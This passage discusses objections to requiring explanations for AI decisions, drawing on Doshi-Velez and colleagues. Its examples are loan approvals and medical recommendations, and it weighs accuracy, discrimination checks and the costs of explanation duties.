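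The second objection is that explainable systems may make more mistakes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would accept a slightly less accurate loan system if they could check that it does not discriminate. In other cases, they might prefer an unexplained system that makes fewer errors, as long as someone checks that the errors do not disproportionately affect protected groups and that they even out for each individual. If every bank in a country buys the same model, the errors do not even out, because an applicant wrongly refused by one bank is refused by all of them.

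Strict duties to explain decisions could also lead people to reject good decisions that are hard to put into words. A doctor might ignore a system's recommendation and choose a worse treatment that she could defend in court. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider this a loss, since finding patterns that people miss is one of the main reasons to use AI. A hospital could reduce this risk by letting doctors rely on good trial results when they cannot explain a recommendation for a particular patient.

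The objection is weaker for loans if only refusals need reasons. A bank could still approve a customer because of a pattern nobody can describe. It would have a problem only when it wanted to refuse someone for such a reason, and it could then approve the loan, ask for more information or have a loan officer decide. Some of the extra loans would go unpaid, and the bank would probably pass part of that cost on to other borrowers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues admitted in 2017 that there was little data on what explanation duties cost, and recommended reviewing the duties periodically.
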